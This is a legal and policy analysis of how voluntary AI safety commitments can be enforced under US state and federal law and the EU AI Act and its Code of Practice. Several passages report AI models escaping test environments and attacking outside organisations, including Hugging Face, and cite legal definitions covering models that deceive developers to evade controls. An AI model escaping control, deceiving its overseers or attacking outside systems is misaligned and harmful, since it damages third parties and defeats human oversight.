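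A vague promise can be worse than none if it persuades people that someone has dealt with the problem. When companies promise to "protect children" or "advance privacy", readers will imagine something specific, but probably different things. Wang and colleagues gave points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and ended up doubting that such general commitments meant much. They recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the company's role. It made little sense to ask firms that mostly do not develop models to secure model weights.

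The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has some of the same problems. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can skip outside testing and say it was not appropriate, and the text does not appoint anyone else to decide.

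The Accord does better on some of these points. It has only four commitments, all aimed at companies that build or supply frontier AI, and most have had set dates since December. Whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December, for example, is a yes-or-no question. The five signers that Wang and colleagues had scored all showed some external testing by 2024, so they should not find it hard to hire an auditor.

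The harder commitments still depend on words that nobody has defined. The controls must be "robust", and the companies must "empower" an internal team. The 2023 commitments also used "empower", and of the five companies that signed both texts, only Google could show that it had empowered its trust and safety staff. On the day the Accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord requires OpenAI to have a team with the power to get such problems fixed, but if executives overrule that team too, the text gives no test for whether they ever empowered it.

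## Can US law punish a developer for breaking its own code?

US law can sometimes punish a developer for breaking its own code, and since January 2026 a California statute has made the breach itself punishable. Like the UCMJ, most of the other laws that could apply define their own offences, such as deceiving customers, which a company may or may not commit when it breaks a promise.

People normally can't sue a company just for breaking a promise to the public. American contract law generally enforces a promise only if someone gave something in return, and the public gives a developer nothing for a safety pledge. At least one person has asked a court to enforce such pledges anyway. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff wants OpenAI to restore an earlier commitment to put 20 per cent of its resources into alignment and safety research, and to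 implement a safety framework it had outlined in its own publication. The plaintiff argues that these demands only hold the company to standards it has "publicly endorsed", but a court needs some legal ground to make those standards binding.

To compare the possible grounds, suppose a developer promises, in the safety framework on its website, that before releasing any new model it will test whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its next model without the test. Nobody is hurt, and for a while nobody outside the company knows the test was skipped.

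### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can enforce it. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

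The FTC has used this law against a company accused of breaking a voluntary industry code. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. According to the FTC, Google then bypassed those settings. Google had also said it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. The FTC alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with that code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability, and a federal judge in California approved the settlement.

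The FTC could demand that money because Google was already under an order. A year earlier, after complaints about its social network Buzz, the company had accepted a ban on misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with privacy programmes. A first violation of section 5 usually leads only to such an order, which typically lasts twenty years. Each later breach of the order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money in federal court. So a developer with a clean record could mislead the public about its safety testing without the FTC making it pay anything for the first violation.

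States have similar laws, and their attorneys general can often seek fines immediately. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total can be large, depending on what a court counts as a violation. In a 2022 case about pelvic implants, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing as violations.

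### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case concerns an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He says the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its models had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

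Breaking an internal policy does not in itself violate California's Unfair Competition Law, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use the breach as evidence that the developer's public assurances were untrue. Similarly, a military prosecutor could cite the Code of Conduct to help prove a charge under Article 98 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

The state's second claim, for public nuisance, does not depend on any promise. Bonta must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares, and the court could then order the company to remove the danger. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also seeks the $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of two defendants, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged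 more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri is right that other developers have disclosed similar incidents. That may be a reason to sue them too, but it does not rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own safeguards. No court has yet decided whether those statements were misleading.

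Other states could bring cases under their own consumer laws. Fifteen of them had already demanded answers about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Private groups have a harder time. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Four nonprofits will have to deal with that rule in their suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order and no money. They rely much less on the companies' promises than on the companies' public warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes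 "really, really badly". Such warnings give a developer's opponents evidence that it knew the risks.

### Vague promises and changed plans

Securities law is another way to punish misleading statements, because investors also rely on what a company says about itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can sue for fraud and seek fines if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that would matter to investors. Investors can sue to recover their losses, but they must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

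Two cases under this law show how much the outcome depends on wording. In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as head of Hewlett-Packard after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of ethics, and the share price fell. A pension fund argued that the company had misled investors by promoting a code that its chief executive was ignoring. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It reasoned that a code of ethics expresses aspirations, and that a company that publishes one is not claiming that everyone obeys it.

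SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into US government networks, had published a more specific "Security Statement" on its website, describing its password rules and its limits on who could use which systems. The SEC alleged that the statement was fraudulent because the company's real controls were badly deficient. In 2024 a federal judge in New York let that claim go ahead but threw out others based on general assurances in press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court ruled on whether the statement was fraudulent.

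Most sentences in the codes that developers have signed are closer to Hewlett-Packard's code than to the Security Statement. A court would struggle to decide whether a company had lied when it promised "robust" controls, but it could much more easily compare a description of a particular test with what happened.

A company that breaks a promise may have meant to keep it when it made it, so under ordinary fraud law the plaintiff usually has to prove that the company never intended to. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra protection against private investors who sue over plans and forecasts, provided that the company attached meaningful warnings or did not know the statement was false. This protection does not cover an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement with the SEC on 10 November 2026, and a company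 in that position has to be more careful about what it promises.

The developer that skipped its biological test had specifically promised to run it, so it could not easily dismiss the promise as an aspiration. It would do better to argue that it had intended to run the test and changed its mind. That defence is weak if the framework was still on the website on launch day, when a customer would take it as a description of how the company had handled the new model. The defence is hopeless if the launch announcement said the company had followed its framework. The FTC could then seek an order, and California could seek fines. But if the developer had openly deleted the promise a week before launch, neither would have much of a deception case.

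### Statutes that hold a developer to its own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, closes part of this gap. Its operative text requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined for that alone. Some people describe SB 53 as only a transparency law, possibly because the official summary at the front of the bill leaves out "comply with".

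The duty applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must explain their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models that a company uses only internally. The legislature did not set the thresholds for dangerous abilities or specify which tests to run.

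Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. He has to prove what the framework required and that the developer did not do it. He does not have to show that anybody was misled or hurt. The fine depends on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have complied but still face one for not complying.

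In California, a developer writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. The military has no close equivalent. Article 92 of the UCMJ can make it a crime to break a general order, but a superior writes the order.

A developer that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write easy ones. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company might try to drop a test from its framework, release the model the next day and tell the public weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied, or that leaving it on the website was misleading, but the statute does not settle the question.

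SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It enforces only the developer's own framework, so each signer of the White House Accord can choose how much of the Accord becomes binding on it in California by deciding which promises to copy into that framework.

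### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

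OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

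The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So the accusation produced no public ruling that other developers could learn from.

The dispute raised the question of how courts should read an ambiguous framework, which is likely to come up again. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which here would favour the state. When a statute that imposes a penalty is ambiguous, they tend to read it in the defendant's favour. A framework enforced under SB 53 is a little like both. If judges choose the second approach, developers will benefit from writing unclear frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about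 it.

SB 53 may not have helped much with the July incident either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. Models that break into another company's computers could fall outside both parts of the definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites recent assessments that US state laws may be badly equipped for such events.

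This may help explain why Bonta built his case on older laws. The title page of his complaint names only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. However, the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff borrow violations of other laws, so a case under it could still draw on SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and likewise requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

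Illinois goes further on evidence by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. California had considered a similar one earlier. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have had outside auditors check each year whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final version only requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors.

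Without an auditor, the skipped biological test might never come to light, though an auditor who asked for the results would probably discover the problem in an afternoon. If it did come to light, SB 53 would offer the most direct case against the developer, because its framework promised the test. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report may be incomplete if it doesn't mention the skipped test, and the developer has made a false statement if it claims to have run it. Skipping the test could therefore lead to two or more violations.

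### Negligence

Normally, only the person who was hurt can sue for negligence. That person must prove that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused the harm. The remedy is compensation, with punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

A company's own code can help to show what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's driving rules. A jury weighs such rules with the other evidence. Breaking one does not automatically make the defendant negligent, because an organisation may ask more of its staff than the law does.

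An industry code can be evidence in the same way, but a company that follows it may still lose. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could keep every promise in the Accord and still be careless.

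Unlike California, Florida sued OpenAI for negligence, and it did so five months earlier. The state filed its case on 1 June against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer law (PPC Land, 2026). The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and others, including a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting, not models escaping from tests. Unusually, the state is suing in place of the victims. The Florida Attorney General asserts authority to bring such common-law claims in the public interest.

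In the example, nobody could sue for negligence over the skipped biological test because nobody was harmed. If a criminal used the model to make a toxin and poisoned several people, the victims could show the jury the framework as evidence that the developer itself thought the test was necessary. They would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on it, which is hard when nobody ran the test. The developer would also blame the criminal, and the victims would have to answer that the test was supposed to prevent exactly this kind of crime.

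Financial losses are harder still to recover. In many states, including California, someone who has suffered no injury or property damage generally cannot sue in negligence for purely economic loss. A business that had to close for a week because of a developer's runaway model might get nothing.

Negligence law follows the military pattern, in which the offence is separate and the code is only evidence. But a company that writes demanding rules for itself gives future plaintiffs something to quote against it, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

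### Government contracts

A government agency can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. The Department of Defense has done this with cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists security practices for organisations that handle sensitive government information. The list does not bind private companies by itself, but many defence contracts require suppliers to follow it.

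If a supplier breaks such a term, the agency can end the contract, claim damages or, in serious cases, bar the company from future work. If the supplier also asks for payment while hiding the breach, it may violate the False Claims Act. Either the Justice Department or a private person acting on the government's behalf can sue under that act. Whoever sues must prove that the supplier knew its claim was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the breach was important enough to affect payment. If the suit succeeds, the supplier owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

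MORSECORP, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a case of this kind. It had told the Department of Defense that it scored 104 out of a possible 110 for following the security list. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported. The government did not need to show that a spy had stolen anything.

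Agencies can put terms about AI models into contracts too. In July 2025 Trump ordered them to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make any supplier that breaks those terms pay for removing its model. A contract could also require an outside audit or a test for biological risks.

If the developer in the example had sold its model to a government agency under a contract that promised the biological test, the agency could act without proving deception or harm. As under SB 53, the law would enforce the code itself. But the developer would owe this duty only to the buyer, who might prefer to overlook a breach and keep the model. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying when it knows a requirement has been broken, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. It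 would then be difficult for anyone else to win under the False Claims Act.

A federal contract can also make a developer's code harder to enforce. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If an agency ordered a model without a safeguard that the developer's framework promised, the developer could argue that California had no power to fine it for delivering that model.

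### The federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, although Barmann notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

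The three bills differ in how much they would leave to developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the biological test could become a condition of release instead of a promise. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A victim of the July incident could then have a claim regardless of what OpenAI had promised. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and any of the three bills would need the signature of a president who has opposed federal legislation on AI.

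Unlike earlier efforts, these bills would not override stronger state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry kept pushing for a federal override, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

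Companies can make such arguments themselves. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries, but expects similar arguments against other transparency laws. xAI also challenged Colorado's law on automated decisions. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law while the case was pending, and that the state replaced it in May with a much narrower one.

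The forced-speech argument mainly threatens the parts of SB 53 that make developers publish things. The duty to comply with a framework regulates conduct, and the First Amendment gives little protection to false commercial statements. But the Attorney General can hardly enforce a framework that a developer doesn't have to write down. If a court struck down the duty to publish, or Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, a developer that skipped a test it had promised would probably face a penalty only if it had also deceived someone, hurt someone or broken a contract.

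## How does the European Union tie a voluntary code to a binding law?

The EU ties its Code of Practice to the AI Act by letting developers that sign and follow the code use it as evidence that they have met their duties under the Act. Developers that do not sign have the same duties and must show that they meet them some other way. The fines are for breaking the Act, so breaking a promise in the code is not in itself an offence.

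### The duties in the Act

The Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other firms can build products on it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

Under Article 53, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk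 must evaluate it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

Article 55 states these duties in very general terms, without specifying which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU usually supplies such details through a harmonised standard, a technical document that an official standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators treat it as complying unless they can show otherwise. Standards take years to write, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice in the meantime.

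A code is weaker evidence of compliance than a standard. A provider may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still decide that what the provider did was not enough. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Under California's SB 53, the case against the developer that skipped its biological weapons test depends on what the developer promised in its own framework. Article 55 requires an evaluation of any model that is for sale in the EU and above the threshold, whether or not the developer promised one, so deleting the promise a week before launch would not help. The Commission would still have to argue that an adequate evaluation needed this particular test. The Code of Practice would support that argument, because it lists biological weapons among the risks that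 signatories must always assess.

### A power that the Commission lost

The original Act also let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but never defined that phrase. On the strongest reading, following the approved code would have become the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

The Commission appears never to have used the power. Instead, on 1 August 2025, it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the Code of Practice was adequate. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union then removed the power in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explaining that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026,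 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The change removed the procedure for approving a code, but Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code. The legislators explain that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can still write common rules itself, and those would bind everyone.

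### What signatories promise

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the experts published three drafts for comment. Developers had their own workshops with the experts but no veto. A company cannot rewrite the code, although it can rewrite its own safety framework at any time.

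The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as three separately authored chapters. The transparency chapter has a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. In the copyright chapter, companies promise, among other things, not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data and to respect websites' machine-readable requests not to be copied.

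The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Its ten commitments follow a model from development to use:

- **Framework.** The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy.
- **Risks.** It always assesses four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
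- **Limits.** It sets measurable risk levels, decides in advance which are acceptable, and goes ahead with developing or selling the model only if the risks are within them.
- **Outside evaluators.** It has qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.
- **Model report.** It tells the AI Office before release how it assessed and reduced the risks. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one.
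- **Incidents.** It reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.
- **Staff.** It assigns responsibility for each risk and does not retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the AI Office.

Several of these commitments fix weaknesses in the Seoul promises, which set no deadline for safety reports on new models. The Code of Practice sets one, though the report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. Companies still choose their own risk limits, as they did at Seoul, but they now have to justify them to a regulator that can read the whole framework, which should make very lax limits harder to defend.

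### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Of the six companies that joined the White House Accord, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of the European code.

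To encourage companies to sign, the Commission offered them a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about how they comply. Signing has no deadline, so a company that refused in 2025 can still sign.

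OpenAI signed because it saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google also signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act for two years, and signed after the Commission declined. Companies like these seem to have signed more because the code was the least burdensome way to comply with the Act than because they supported the law.

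xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta's objection was broader. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went further than the Act itself. The first complaint is odd, since a company that refuses the code has only the general words of Article 55 to work from. The second is more serious, because a guide to complying with a law should not add to that law.

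### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, describes that year as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

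The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to give them access. It can also tell a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the Act intentionally or negligently, ignores a demand for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

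When the Commission decides the size of a fine, it must take into account the commitments a signatory made under a code. It can also make new promises binding. If a provider under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can accept the offer in a formal decision and close the case. The provider chooses what to offer, as it does in a voluntary code, but cannot later drop the promise at will. The July amendments gave the AI Office a similar power over products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. A company that breaks a binding commitment about such a product can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

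Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so if it decides not to act, no national regulator can bring the case instead. The AI Act therefore allows the same outcome as in 1973, when the US government declined to prosecute returned prisoners.

### The first cases

OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the requests as the law's first real test.

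On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, but this has evidently not protected them from scrutiny.

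Their best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or development before release. The OpenAI models in the July incident were experimental. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered these events.

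People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. The companies could reply that Article 55 binds only the provider of a model that is on the market, and that "development" refers to further work on such a model.

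The exclusion also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory. The agents attacked real companies, but neither developer meant them to leave the test environment. The text may therefore subject a careful field trial to the law and exempt an accidental attack on another company, which would be strange.

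Timing could be another problem. The attack on Hugging Face was in July, after the duties had begun but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. OpenAI would probably argue that a fine for July's events would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid both difficulties by investigating the companies' released models instead. It could treat the escapes as evidence that the same staff and safeguards were not adequately managing the risks of those models either. This seems the safer case, but the Commission would have to prove a continuing failure, not just a failure during one week in July.

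### How the design differs from the military one

The EU and the US military both pair a code that carries no penalties with a law that does. The main difference is that the Code of Conduct sets a higher standard than the criminal law, whereas the Code of Practice mostly explains how companies can meet duties they already have. Developers would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks if the EU withdrew its code, but they would have less guidance on how to do it. The UCMJ, by contrast, would not require prisoners to try to escape if a President withdrew the Code of Conduct.

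The Code of Conduct can help a military prosecutor, while a developer cites the Code of Practice in its own defence. In that respect, the Code of Practice is closer to the Department of Defense's 2001 instruction, which could help a prisoner show that he was authorised to talk to his captors.

A prisoner cannot decline the Code of Conduct, even though it has no penalties. The military can expect everyone to aim at an ideal because everyone belongs to the same organisation. Companies could refuse to sign the Code of Practice, so the EU put the compulsory part in the Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

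The Code of Practice goes beyond the law in places, and there it starts to resemble the Code of Conduct. Signatories promise to manage risks during development, before a model is on the market. If the research exemption covers that period, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about their internal testing that no EU law backs. Similarly, the Code of Conduct covers prisoners held outside wartime, like the Pueblo's crew, but Article 98 does not.

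### Is the code really voluntary?

One objection to the European design is that companies are not free to refuse the code. A company that doesn't sign has to devise its own way of complying with the law and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. It can also expect more requests for information, while the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A large company can afford to write its own compliance plan, but a small one may have to sign because it cannot pay the lawyers. When France, Germany and Italy proposed codes for these models in 2023, they used the phrase "mandatory self-regulation".

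The usual reply is that the duties are compulsory and only the method is optional. The experts who drafted the safety and security chapter described it as specifying "a way of complying", in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only one of its three chapters, and neither broke the law by doing so. The reply became stronger in July 2026, when the Commission lost the power it might have used to impose the code on everyone.

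This is convincing where the code only spells out what the Act already requires, but less so where the code adds something. The Act requires a company to evaluate its most capable models, but does not expressly require outsiders to do it. It also requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by results such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and a five-day deadline. Kaplan therefore had a point, at least on these subjects, when he complained that the code goes further than the Act.

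These additions might still affect a company that has not signed. When the Commission judges whether Meta's own methods are adequate, it would naturally compare them with what the signatories do. Officials could come to treat using an outside evaluator as the normal standard and ask Meta why it has none. To fine Meta, however, they would have to show that it had broken Article 55, not just that it had departed from the code. Meta could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which would then have to decide how much of the Code of Practice the Act requires.

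## What can replace a chain of command among competing firms?

The EU put the compulsory part of its scheme in a statute because it cannot give AI companies orders. Everyone the military code covers has a superior who can give them orders, and all of them ultimately answer to the President. No one has that authority over Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump could ask their leaders to sign the Accord, but he could not order them to carry it out. Each chief executive answers to a board and to investors, who want that company to win.

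A company can also leave a voluntary code or refuse to join it. A soldier who walks off before his enlistment ends commits an offence under the UCMJ, and a prisoner of war is not free to leave. But a developer could withdraw from the Accord by announcing its withdrawal, and Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

Prisoners in the same camp generally want to survive, get home and deny their captors a propaganda victory, so one man's resistance usually helps the rest. AI developers, however, compete for customers, researchers and investors. If one delays a model to finish a safety test, its rivals benefit.

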